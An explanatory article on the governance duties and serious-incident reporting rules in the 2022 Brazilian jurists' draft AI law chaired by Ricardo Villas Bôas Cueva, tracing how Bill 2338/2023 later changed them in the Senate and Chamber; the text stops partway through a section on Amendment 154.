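# Governance duties and serious incident reporting in the draft AI law of Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva's commission of jurists

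## What is the jurists' draft, and what was Cueva's part in it?

The jurists' draft is a proposed 45-article Brazilian law on artificial intelligence that a commission of 18 jurists wrote for the Federal Senate in 2022. The commission's chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. The commission delivered the text to the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, on 6 December 2022. Congress never voted on it in that form. Most of it went into Bill 2338/2023, which Pacheco introduced in May 2023 and which is still pending in the lower house.

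The draft covers subjects ranging from the rights of people denied credit by an algorithm to copyright exceptions for data mining. Articles 19 and 20 require those who supply or use AI systems to set up internal governance, and Article 31 requires them to report serious security incidents to a public authority. Both duties depend on definitions and risk categories set out earlier in the draft.

### Why the Senate wanted a commission, and how it worked

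By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills to consider: Bill 5.051 of 2019, Bill 21 of 2020 and Bill 872 of 2021. On 17 February Pacheco set up the commission to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text that could replace all three. The jurists had 120 days, and in July they got 120 more.

Cueva went through the timetable at the delivery meeting, whose minutes are Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission held public hearings on four days in April and May, with twelve panels. It then took 102 written submissions from civil society, government bodies, academics, companies and individuals. On 18 May the members took stock and split into five sub-groups:

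- concepts, foundations and principles
- rights and governance rules
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment
- measures to encourage innovation
- supervision and enforcement

An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June. Bruno Bioni, a member of the commission, said it had spent two of its three phases of work listening.

None of the twelve panels had incident reporting as its announced subject. The closest were the 13 May panels on accountability, governance and oversight, which covered civil liability, the design of the enforcement body, and codes of ethics and good practice. Speakers may well have raised incidents anyway.

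The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022. In the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the rapporteur Laura Schertel Mendes said the commission had heard more than 50 experts. She stressed that the members had agreed on the text unanimously, which she said they had not expected. The public saw the draft only after its formal delivery five days after the meeting, because it still needed small formal corrections.

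Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) is more than 900 pages long, but the draft law and its explanatory memorandum take up only about 50 of them. The report also includes an annex of written submissions, which takes up about 300 pages, and a survey of regulators in 31 OECD countries.

### Who the draft applies to

Mendes told the commission that the whole structure rests on two figures, the provider and the operator.

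A provider (*fornecedor*) is a person or organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges. An operator (*operador*) is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a software company sells a diagnostic tool to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the operator. The patient is neither, but has rights as an affected person. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and runs it on its customers fits both definitions.

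Mendes explained that the commission chose the word "operator" to avoid confusion. Some foreign texts call the same figure the "user", but Brazilians take a user to be the consumer at the end of the chain. Providers and operators together are AI actors, or *agentes de inteligência artificial* in Portuguese, a term that does not refer to autonomous AI agents.

The draft defines "AI system" broadly, as a computer system with some degree of autonomy that infers how to reach given objectives, through machine learning or through logic and knowledge representation. The system must also produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. This definition covers both a modest credit-scoring model and a large chatbot.

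Article 32 of the jurists' draft left the executive to choose the competent authority, the federal body responsible for implementing and enforcing the law. Mendes gave practical reasons for having a central authority: someone must receive companies' impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and check that AI actors meet their obligations. The lack of a named authority matters particularly for incident reporting, because someone must receive the reports.

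### The three pillars

Mendes said the draft had three pillars: rights for affected people, a grading of systems by risk, and governance measures for the organisations behind those systems. The memorandum says the draft aims to combine a risk-based approach with a rights-based one, and it rejects the idea that Brazil must choose between protecting people and encouraging innovation.

**Rights.** Anyone whom an AI system affects has six rights, whatever the system's level of risk:

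- to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system
- to get an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction
- to contest decisions or predictions that have legal effects or significantly affect their interests
- to have human participation in decisions, taking account of context and the state of the technology
- to be free from discrimination and have discriminatory bias corrected
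- to have their privacy and personal data protected

The jurists paid particular attention to discrimination. According to the memorandum, the draft should not be a legal transplant from abroad. The jurists took its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism.

Before a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must do a preliminary assessment to classify its risk. Mendes called this simple because the provider only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. The provider must document the assessment even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk, and the competent authority can reclassify the system. A fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment can lead to penalties.

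The draft bans AI systems in its top tier, excessive risk. This tier covers subliminal techniques that lead people to act in ways harmful to their health or safety, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end. It also covers social scoring by public bodies, in which a universal score based on behaviour or personality governs access to goods, services and public policies. The draft bans such scoring only where it is "illegitimate or disproportionate", which leaves room for argument about what scoring a government may still do.

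The draft treats continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, separately. The state could use it for public security only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation tied to an individual criminal case. The draft also limits this use to the prosecution of crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress.

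High-risk systems are legal but carry heavier obligations. Article 17 lists 14 purposes that put a system in this tier, among them:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks
- admission to schools and the monitoring of students
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers
- access to essential services and credit scoring
- medical uses, including help with diagnosis
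- the administration of justice, criminal investigation and border control

Mendes said the list was deliberately not illustrative, so that companies could be sure what counts as high-risk. But Article 18 lets the competent authority add new uses to either tier if they meet just one of nine criteria, after a public consultation, a public hearing and a regulatory impact analysis. One criterion is that a similar system has already caused harm. Incident reports would give the authority evidence on that criterion, although the draft does not link the two.

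The tier also changes who has to prove what in court. If a high-risk or excessive-risk system causes damage, the provider or operator is liable without proof of fault, in proportion to its part in the damage. For other systems, the law presumes fault unless the provider or operator disproves it. Consumer cases stay under the consumer protection code.

**Governance.** Article 19 sets general governance duties for every AI system, and Article 20 adds more for high-risk ones. Mendes described the general measures as few and mostly about transparency. She also said the commission debated whether the public sector needed its own chapter. The members decided against it and wrote a single article of additional obligations for high-risk systems in the public sector.

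Mendes mentioned incident reporting in half a sentence, between civil liability and codes of good practice, and did not include it in any of the three pillars she presented.

### What Cueva did and what he said

Cueva chaired the commission but should not be considered the author of its text. Mendes, the rapporteur, was responsible for pulling the draft together. She called the report a collective work rather than her own, and credited the coordinators of the five sub-groups, Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente, with producing several of its chapters. The minutes list coordinators and subjects separately, so it is not certain who led the work on rights and governance rules.

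Cueva's colleagues credited him with getting 18 people to agree. Mendes called his leadership firm and serene, and Claudia Lima Marques called it gentle and decisive. Such praise is common at closing sessions and should be read with some caution. Still, Thiago Sombra noted that the members were very different from one another, and the vote on 1 December passed without dissent.

Cueva's remarks were mostly about process. When the commission approved the report, he said the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions the commission had gathered. He said there had been a fear of doing too little or too much, and that the commission now seemed to have agreed on difficult matters. At the delivery meeting, he said he hoped the jurists had done neither. He also described their task as producing "an embryo of regulation".

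Cueva did not discuss the content of the governance duties or the duty to report incidents at either meeting. He said that the report justified all of the commission's political and technical choices, but the memorandum does not justify the incident reporting duty. It gives reasons for the risk tiers, the impact assessments and the liability rules, but does not mention Article 31. The members may have argued about these choices in private, as Cueva said they had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones. Nothing he said at these two meetings supports attributing a particular reading of Articles 19, 20 or 31 to him.

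Sombra called the text a starting point that would need further discussion and changes in Congress. Juliano Maranhão pointed out that the jurists had dealt only with relations between providers, operators, users and affected people, and had left the environment, employment and public investment for later debates. Doneda, who had helped write Brazil's data protection law, was too ill to attend the vote and died before the commission delivered its report. Fabrício de Mota Alves called him a pillar of all their work, and the jurists dedicated the report to him.

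### What happened to the draft in Congress

Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) name Pacheco as the author of Bill 2338/2023, which carried most of the jurists' text. A special Senate committee received almost 200 amendments and approved the bill without a roll call after a deal between the parties, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024, and the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, arranged for a special committee to start work on 20 May 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings by the end of September. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled the committee's debate and decision for November and December, but the timetable slipped. In December 2025 the executive proposed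 a complementary bill to create a national system of AI regulation and governance, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). It would make the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the competent authority that the jurists had left unnamed. Motta then aimed for a committee vote by 9 June 2026, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He postponed it that day because the Chamber was still drafting its text and he wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026).

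The bill was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber on 19 November 2026, when Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) listed it among the government's priorities for the end of the year. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting. The official notice, Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*, refers to pending bills generally and names the budget, but not the AI bill. Grandi's *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026) reports that the recess is due to begin on 23 December and that the deputies elected in 2026 take their seats on 1 February 2027.

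## What must providers and operators do before anything goes wrong?

Article 19 of the jurists' draft sets governance duties for every AI system, and Article 20 adds further duties for high-risk ones. The memorandum that Senado Federal published with the draft presents this structure as proportionate, with stricter regulation where the setting in which people use the technology carries greater potential risks.

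Article 13 requires the provider to classify the system in a preliminary assessment before release, to find out which layer applies. Operators have no such duty. For a general-purpose system, which can serve many different ends, the assessment must cover the purposes the provider indicates. If the competent authority reclassifies a system as high-risk, the high-risk measures become compulsory.

### Six duties for every system

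Article 19 requires AI actors to set up governance structures and internal processes that can guarantee the security of their systems and the rights of the people affected. These must include at least:

- transparency about the use of AI in dealings with people, including clear and informative interfaces
- transparency about the governance measures that the organisation has adopted in developing and using the system
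- data management that mitigates and prevents discriminatory bias
- lawful data processing, with privacy by design and by default and techniques that minimise the use of personal data
- suitable separation and organisation of the data for training, testing and validation
- information security from the system's design through to its operation

Transparency about governance requires a company to tell people that it uses AI and how it controls that AI. Article 7 supports this by giving people a right to certain information before they sign up for or use a system. They can learn who operates it, which governance measures the organisation took, and what it did about security, discrimination and reliability.

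The bias duty covers indirect as well as deliberate discrimination. Under the draft's definition, discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. A person's home address could be such a criterion where neighbourhoods differ sharply by race and income.

The draft law creates a legal duty to separate data, which is already good practice in machine learning. Developers train a model on one set of data, use a second to choose between versions of it, and keep a third for the final test. If the same records appear in both training and testing, the model can do well by memorising the answers, and the test won't show how it will perform on new people.

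The data protection duty probably adds the least, because Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, already applies to AI systems that process personal data.

All six duties apply from the system's conception until its owner shuts it down. If a company checked its data for bias at launch and later retrained the system on data from two years of new customers, it would presumably have to check again.

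The draft does not specify how much is enough to meet these duties. Four of the six require only "adequate" measures, and the draft leaves more detailed rules to the competent authority. It also encourages voluntary codes of good practice, which the authority may treat as a sign of good faith. A small company could not tell from the text alone whether it was complying, though some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both spam filters and customer service bots.

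### What Article 20 adds for high-risk systems

The high-risk measures mostly turn general aims into things that an inspector could ask to see.

AI actors must document how the system works and the decisions behind its construction, implementation and use, from design to discontinuation. Article 19 also requires technical documentation before release and updates to it during use. This requirement appears among the general duties but applies only to high-risk systems. For other systems, the only document the draft expressly requires before release is the record of the preliminary assessment.

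**Logs and tests.** The system must have tools that automatically record its operation, so that people can check its accuracy and robustness and look for discriminatory effects. AI actors must also test whether the system is reliable enough for its sector and type of use. These include tests of robustness, accuracy, precision and coverage, but the draft sets no pass marks.

**Bias controls.** AI actors must check their data for human prejudice in how it is collected and organised, classification errors, missing information about affected groups, and unrepresentative samples. They must also take corrective measures to keep the system from absorbing and amplifying structural social biases. These controls include an inclusive development team. The search for diversity should guide the team's composition, but the draft sets no quota and no way of measuring success.

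AI actors must take technical measures to make results explainable. They must also give operators and potentially affected people general information about the model's logic and criteria. Anyone with an interest in a particular result can ask for information that lets them interpret it, subject to trade secrets. Without these technical measures, a company might struggle to honour the right to an explanation in Article 8, which sets a 15-day deadline that can be extended once.

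The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and recognise the tendency to trust machines too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to intervene in the system or stop it.

High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, in which functionally independent people study the system's risks, benefits and safeguards. The conclusions are public, again subject to trade secrets. Public bodies must also hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system, and must stop using it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks the assessment identifies.

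### A shop's chatbot and a bank's credit score

Suppose a clothes shop licenses a chatbot from a software company to answer questions about sizes, stock and returns. The software company is the provider and the shop is the operator. This use is not among the 14 high-risk purposes, so the software company records its preliminary assessment and both companies have only the six general duties.

Customers might see a notice that they are talking to an AI system and a page on how the companies control it. The companies would also check that the system does not serve some customers worse than others, such as those who write in non-standard Portuguese. They would handle names and order numbers lawfully, keep training and test data apart, and protect the system against intruders. They would not need automatic logs, technical documentation or a human overseer.

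A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it on loan applicants, for example, is both provider and operator. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the bank must meet all the duties in Articles 19 and 20.

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would have to document why it chose its variables and log how the system operates. It would need to test whether scores are accurate for groups that rarely got loans in the past, since a model trained on past borrowers has little data on them. Someone at the bank would need the knowledge and authority to overrule a score. A rejected applicant could ask for help in interpreting the score, and the public could read the conclusions of the impact assessment.

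The tier depends on the purpose, so the chatbot could become high-risk without any change to its code. If the shop began using it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing their creditworthiness. The shop would then have to take the measures in Article 20. But the draft handles this case poorly, because only the provider has to classify a system, and it does so before release. An operator that later changes the use has no express duty to reclassify the system, so any correction would depend on the authority noticing. The impact assessment depends on the same classification.

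### Duties that an operator may be unable to meet

Article 19 binds both providers and operators without dividing the work between them, which seems to be its weakest point. A shop that uses a software company's chatbot can put up a notice and protect its customer records. Read literally, Article 19 also makes the shop responsible for checking the training data for bias and separating them from the test data, but the shop can do neither because it has never seen the training data.

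On a more generous reading, adequate data management for a shop might consist of asking its supplier for written assurances, and going elsewhere if it gets none. The competent authority could also set different requirements for small businesses and startups. But Article 19 does not expressly allow an operator to rely on its supplier, or require a provider to hand over the information. The draft expressly requires measures to inform operators about how a model works, but only for high-risk systems. The shop would therefore have weaker grounds for demanding answers than a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool.

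But excusing operators altogether would be a mistake. Two senators, Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus, proposed making developers solely responsible for impact assessments, arguing that developers best understand the risks of their technology. As a fallback, they proposed that organisations using a system answer only for their own modifications. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the special Senate committee's rapporteur, accepted this only in part in his report to the committee, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024). He excused distributors, who only pass a system on, but not organisations that use it, because users can enrich the system with data or reconfigure it. The same reasoning applies to Article 19. If the shop feeds years of customer conversations into its chatbot, it may be the only party able to check them.

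### What the Senate committee changed

Shortly before the Senate voted on 10 December 2024, Gomes put a revised text to the committee in *Complementação de Voto*. The full Senate could still amend that text, so the version it adopted may differ from the committee's.

Article 17 of the committee's text reduces the general governance duties to one sentence, which requires AI actors to guarantee the security of their systems and respect the rights of affected people and groups, under regulations still to come. It keeps the aims that open the jurists' Article 19 but drops the governance structures, the internal processes and the six measures.

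Some of the six are still covered elsewhere in the draft. Article 5 gives people affected by any AI system the right to know that they are interacting with one, the right to data protection, and the right to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Article 17 still mentions security. For ordinary systems, the main losses are transparency about governance, separation of data, and the explicit duty to have preventive processes. The shop would still be in breach if its chatbot discriminated unlawfully, but the law would no longer specify what the shop had to do beforehand. Regulations could restore some of that detail.

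The detailed duties now apply only to high-risk systems. Article 18 divides them between the developer, roughly the jurists' provider, and the deployer (*aplicador*), roughly their operator. The developer keeps records of its governance measures so that it can give the deployer the necessary information. It also tests the system's safety and records its operation. The deployer evaluates the results for accuracy and discrimination, and documents reliability tests and the degree of human supervision. Both must mitigate bias where the system's application creates a risk of discrimination.

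This division of duties is an improvement. Each party must take the measures that fit its own stage of the system's life, and all of them must share necessary information, subject to trade secret protection. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as its developer. This rule would help with the shop that started using its chatbot for instalment credit, provided the new use counted as high-risk.

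Other changes loosen the duties. Article 18 requires "reasonable efforts", lets sector regulators relax or waive obligations, and does not mention an inclusive team. Human oversight moves to Article 8, which lifts the requirement if oversight is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as there are effective alternatives. That article omits the jurists' point about trusting machines too much. Article 18 may also contain a drafting error. The jurists required measures to make results explainable (*explicabilidade*), but Article 18 has *aplicabilidade* (applicability) in a sentence that is otherwise about interpreting results.

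The committee added one duty that might apply to the shop. Its Article 19 requires AI systems that generate synthetic content, including text, to attach an identifier to that content. The wording covers any system, but the article is in a section headed "high-risk systems", so it is unclear whether an ordinary chatbot would need to comply.

Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment voluntary, though a sector regulator can still demand one. A company that does one gets credit for good practice and may receive priority in conformity assessments. Gomes said the committee had considerably relaxed the assessment rules to respect and encourage economic freedom. But a company that skips the assessment must still meet the duties for high-risk systems if its system is high-risk. It could be subject to those duties without realising it, and the authority would have no record of how it had classified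 its system.

Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the committee, proposed taking credit scoring off the high-risk list. In a June 2024 report, Gomes replied that credit scoring undeniably had important consequences for people and should stay on the list. But the same report rejected, without giving a reason, Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment to put credit scoring on the list with an exception for fraud detection. Credit scoring is not among the 12 high-risk purposes in the later committee text.

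The bank might still fall under the item on access to essential private services, if regulators counted credit as one. Sector regulators would settle the details of the list and could add new uses. If they left credit scoring out, the bank's governance duties would shrink to roughly those of the shop.

### Is a floor under all systems worth having?

Gomes thanked business bodies such as the banking federation FEBRABAN and civil society groups such as the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede for their contributions. He said the views he received often conflicted, but did not record who had asked for what. The opposing arguments therefore have to come from the senators' amendments, the rapporteur's reasons and the jurists' memorandum, and should not be attributed to any one of these groups.

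One argument for narrowing the duties is that most AI is ordinary. Gomes listed text recognition, spelling correction, antivirus software, spam filters and computer-controlled opponents in video games as uses that pose no significant risk and need no specific regulation. Under the jurists' Article 19, the maker of a spellchecker would owe the same six duties as the maker of a chatbot. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, had also warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. Senator Izalci Lucas proposed limiting the whole law to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected this, so even the narrower text kept a few obligations for everyone.

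The jurists argued for minimum requirements because AI already affects people every day, through content recommendations, targeted advertising, and decisions on credit and public benefits. They wanted basic rights and corresponding governance duties to apply to every interaction between a person and a machine. A main aim was to reduce the information gap between companies and the public.

Credit scoring illustrates another reason to set minimum duties for systems outside the high-risk list. A law that attaches nearly all its detailed duties to that list depends heavily on the list being right, and political bargaining can change it. If credit scoring were dropped from the list, providers and operators would still have six specific duties under the jurists' draft, but under the committee's text they would have only those in one general sentence and any that regulations added. Gomes recognized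 part of this problem when he defended an open list, partly because companies with risky but unlisted uses would otherwise gain an unfair competitive advantage.

The objection that the rules burden trivial systems is reasonable for some of the six duties, especially if every operator has to meet all of them. It is much weaker for the preliminary assessment, which Mendes described as a simple check against a list. Regulators could have exempted spellcheckers and spam filters from it. Making the assessment voluntary for everyone saves most companies little work and eliminates the only record of how a company classified its system.

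The Chamber of Deputies was still drafting its own text in June 2026 and could broaden or narrow these duties. Some of the baseline duties might also return through a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved that bill the same month. The bill includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination.

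## What must be reported when something goes seriously wrong?

Article 31 of the jurists' draft requires AI actors to report serious security incidents to the competent authority within a "reasonable" time that the authority sets. The authority then checks how serious the incident is and, if necessary, orders the provider or operator to reverse or mitigate its effects. Article 31 is the only article in its chapter in the Senado Federal's published version of the draft.

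### Who has to report

Every provider and operator must report serious incidents, whatever the risk level of their systems. A clothes shop with a chatbot has the same duty as a bank with a credit-scoring model. This seems right, because the provider's classification before release is partly a guess, and a serious incident in a supposedly harmless system is good evidence that the guess was wrong.

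But Article 31, like Article 19, does not divide the duties between provider and operator. Suppose a hospital notices that its diagnostic software misses tumours in scans from one type of machine. The hospital knows which of its patients are at risk, and the software company knows which other hospitals use the software with that machine. Read literally, Article 31 requires both to report, but neither has to warn the other, and each might assume the other has told the authority.

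The article also does not expressly require an AI system to have played any part in the incident, so regulations would have to settle how much the system must have contributed. Read literally, the article would require an electricity company that uses AI to answer customers' emails to report a power cut after a storm, though no authority is likely to read it that way.

### Does a harmful mistake count as a security incident?

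Article 31 gives four examples of what it covers:

- risk to people's lives and physical integrity
- interruption of critical infrastructure operations
- serious damage to property or the environment
- serious violations of fundamental rights

The word "including" makes the list open, but the examples all illustrate a "serious security incident", which the draft does not define. In data protection, a security incident usually means that someone has stolen, altered or destroyed data, or that the data have become unavailable. An AI system can do great harm without any of this. The bank might retrain its credit-scoring model and find months later that it has been rejecting creditworthy applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods.

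The broader reading, which would cover the bank's case, is probably better. The Portuguese word *segurança* means both "safety" and "security". When the jurists meant information security, as in Article 19, they wrote *segurança da informação*. The chapter's heading refers simply to "serious incidents". Listing environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights would also be odd if only security breaches counted, though a breach can lead to either.

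A company facing a fine could still reasonably argue for the narrow reading, which the jurists could have ruled out in one sentence. The ANPD's rules on personal data define a security incident as a confirmed adverse event that violates the confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity of the data. Diário Oficial da União (2024), the federal gazette, published those rules in April 2024, after the jurists had finished. The hospital's missed tumours would not count under that definition, because the scans stayed private, intact and available. If the ANPD also became the competent authority for AI, it might reuse the definition it already had.

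### Why risk is enough for life but not for property

A risk to life or physical integrity is enough to trigger the duty to report. For property and the environment, the examples require serious damage, and for infrastructure they require an actual interruption. The jurists did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that money can make up for most damage to property but not for a death. Another is that many malfunctions put some property at risk, and an authority that received a report of each one would struggle to find the important ones.

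This reasoning works less well for infrastructure and the environment. Suppose an AI system that controls a city's water network is about to shut off the supply when an engineer stops it. The supply is not interrupted, so the infrastructure example does not apply. The operator would have to report the near miss only if it endangered people or the authority treated it as serious on other grounds. Environmental damage can also be as permanent as an injury.

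The draft sets no minimum level of risk to life either. An autonomous car creates some risk on every trip, and Article 31 can't sensibly require a report of each one. It presumably covers events such as a car running a red light and narrowly missing a pedestrian. The authority would have to decide how close a miss must be before it has to be reported.

### What Article 31 leaves out

Regulations could fill many of the gaps in Article 31, and some details do belong there. But the draft itself leaves out:

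- a definition of a serious security incident
- the moment when the time limit starts to run
- the contents of a report
- notice to the people harmed
- publication of incidents, even in summary form
- near misses, except where they put life or physical integrity at risk
- protection for people who report

The most serious omission may be that Article 31 does not require anyone to notify victims. A patient whose tumour the software missed might need another scan quickly, and the right to an explanation is of little use if they do not know that anything went wrong.

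Other organisations would not necessarily learn of the incident either. Article 43 creates a public database, but only for the impact assessments of high-risk systems. The authority must write annual reports on its own activities and could choose to include incidents in them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the diagnostic software could therefore read about the risks its provider had foreseen, but might find no record of the incident.

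Article 31 also relies on companies to report themselves. An employee who discovers that their employer has concealed an incident gets no special reporting channel or protection against dismissal. Affected people would first have to know about the incident, and they can petition the authority about an operator only after they have complained to the operator and it has failed to resolve the problem in time.

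### A second duty, for unexpected risks

Article 24 §5, at the end of an article on how to carry out an impact assessment, adds another reporting duty. If AI actors learn of an unexpected risk to people's rights after a system has gone on the market or into service, they must immediately inform the competent authority and the people affected by the system.

This duty is stricter than Article 31. It applies even when there has been no incident or harm and the risk is not serious. It requires notice "immediately", so the authority has no deadline to set. It also requires notice to the people affected. A bank that discovers an unexpected risk of discrimination therefore has to warn its customers at once, yet Article 31 would not require it to tell them about discrimination that had already happened. In practice the two duties would often overlap, since an incident tends to reveal an unexpected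 risk.

The duty to report unexpected risks in Article 24 §5 adds more if it covers all systems than if it covers only high-risk ones. Article 22 requires an impact assessment only for high-risk systems, and Article 24 sets out the method, which ends with monitoring. In Brazilian drafting, a numbered paragraph normally supplements or qualifies the main rule of its article. Read this way, §5 is part of monitoring a high-risk system, and the shop with the chatbot would not have this duty.

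The wording of Article 24 §5 suggests that the duty is not limited to high-risk systems. It refers to AI actors without qualification, whereas the jurists wrote "high-risk" in Articles 19 §2, 20 and 25 when they wanted to limit a duty. The rule's purpose also favours wide coverage, because an unexpected risk is most informative when it comes from a system that everyone thought was harmless. Still, the rule's position in the draft is a strong argument for the narrower reading, and a court could easily adopt it. The jurists would have done better to put both reporting duties in the same chapter.

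### Penalties and the incentive to stay silent

Article 36 would treat a failure to report like any other infraction. The authority could issue a warning, publicise the infraction, ban the company from using certain databases, or exclude it for up to five years from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision. It could also partly or fully suspend the system's development, supply or operation, either temporarily or permanently.

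Fines can reach R$50 million per infraction. For private companies, the draft also sets a limit of 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. The wording is clumsy, but it most naturally means that R$50 million remains the ceiling. A group with R$1 billion in Brazilian revenue would then risk up to R$20 million per infraction, and a group with R$10 billion would risk R$50 million rather than R$200 million. Suspension would therefore probably worry the largest technology companies more than a fine.

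When the authority sets a penalty, it must consider good faith, cooperation and prompt corrective measures. It must also consider how serious the infraction was, how much damage it did and whether the company has offended before. A company that reported early and fixed the problem could reasonably hope for leniency, although the draft does not list voluntary reporting as a factor or promise a particular reduction.

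A report could still cost the company a lot. It alerts the authority to possible breaches of other duties, and the company must compensate victims in full whatever the administrative penalty. The draft does not make reports confidential or limit their use in court. If the hospital's software company thinks that nobody else will notice the missed tumours, it may decide not to report them. An explicitly lower penalty for companies that report promptly, or a higher one for those that conceal incidents, would have given it more reason to report.

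### The model in data protection law

Article 31 appears to follow Article 48 of the LGPD. Article 48, as quoted in government slides on gov.br, requires data controllers (the organisations that decide how to use personal data) to report security incidents that may cause significant risk or damage. They must report within a reasonable time, as defined by the authority. The jurists' sentence on the deadline is almost identical.

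But the jurists left three provisions of Article 48 out of Article 31. Article 48 requires the controller to inform the people whose data are involved as well as the authority, lists the information a report must contain, and lets the ANPD order wide publicity for an incident.

The LGPD also shows how long it can take to replace "reasonable" with a specific number. Article 48 had been in force since August 2020, according to the ANPD's regulatory impact analysis. The timeline in the ANPD director's opinion on the draft rules (Rael, 2023, *Voto nº 8/2023/DIR/JR/ANPD*) starts on 22 February 2021, when the agency opened the project and put 13 questions to the public. It received 98 contributions through this call and a series of technical meetings. Staff wrote a first version, which the directors discussed at four meetings in July and August 2022. A legal opinion, a new version and a public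 consultation followed.

The ANPD adopted the final rules, Resolution 15/2024, on 24 April 2024, more than three years after opening the project. Once controllers learn that an incident has affected personal data, they now have three working days to inform the ANPD and the people concerned. Small organisations have twice as long. Controllers can add details to their report to the ANPD within 20 working days. Before the resolution, the ANPD had only recommended a deadline of two working days, according to the law firm Opice Blum (2024).

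Rael also added authenticity to the staff's definition of an incident and kept the longer deadline for small organisations, which the staff had wanted to abolish. He removed extra criteria for judging whether an incident significantly affects people, because he found them unclear and thought they needed more reflection. The ANPD had by then been working on the project for two years and was dealing only with personal data, while an AI authority would have to compare harms as different as a biased credit score, a power cut and a polluted river.

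The jurists' draft would have taken effect one year after publication, and it requires a public consultation, a public hearing and an impact analysis before the authority issues regulations. If the AI authority worked at the ANPD's pace, companies would have had no fixed reporting deadline for about two years after the law took effect, even if work had begun on the day of publication. The authority might have been faster, since it could have borrowed from the ANPD's Resolution 15/2024, which requires controllers to keep a record of every incident for at least five years, including unreported incidents and the reasons for not reporting them. A similar rule for AI would let inspectors check whether companies were interpreting "serious" too narrowly.

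### How the Senate committee changed the reporting duties

Bill 2338/2023 incorporated the jurists' Article 31, which became Article 42 in Gomes's text for the committee. All AI actors would still have to report "serious security incidents", a term that remains undefined. The list of examples now also includes serious violations of information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process.

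Reports would go to the regulator for the sector concerned, or to the ANPD if the sector has no regulator. A bank would presumably report to the central bank and a hospital to a health regulator, which know their fields better than a general AI authority would. But if the same model failed in a bank and a hospital, both regulators might miss the connection. The ANPD would issue general rules on how to report, and could use them to make regulators share the reports they receive.

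A more worrying change is that nobody has to report until the sector authority has set both a deadline and criteria for seriousness. This is fairer to companies, which would know what the authority expected before they risked a fine. But a slow regulator can keep the duty from taking effect, and the committee's text sets no date by which regulators must act. Article 48 of the LGPD at least imposed a duty while the ANPD was working out the details. The jurists' Article 31 was less clear because it also referred to future regulations, but it did not expressly make the duty wait for them.

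The duty to report unexpected risks remains in Article 25 §7, again in the section on impact assessments. The risk or impact must now be "relevant" as well as unexpected. AI actors must immediately inform the sector authority and the other actors in the supply chain, so the hospital and the software company, which previously did not have to warn each other, would now have to. They must inform affected people only "when necessary", and the text does not specify who decides. This duty applies even if no deadline or severity criteria have been set. A provider might therefore have to report a risk of harm before any regulator had activated the duty to report the harm itself.

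Whistleblowers would gain a little protection, because the ANPD would receive anonymous complaints and set up ways to keep complainants' identities secret. Companies' voluntary governance programmes could also encourage staff to report irregularities. But the text does not expressly protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The public database still covers impact assessments but not incidents.

The penalties are largely the same, except that public bodies would no longer face fines. The committee also inserted "or" before the 2% limit, which makes an already awkward sentence harder to read and might let someone argue that a large company's fine can exceed R$50 million.

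### The dispute over Amendment 154

Senator Marcos Rogério's Amendment 154 would have shortened the list of examples by removing serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process. He argued that these terms were ambiguous and open to excessive interpretation, and so threatened legal certainty and regulatory balance.

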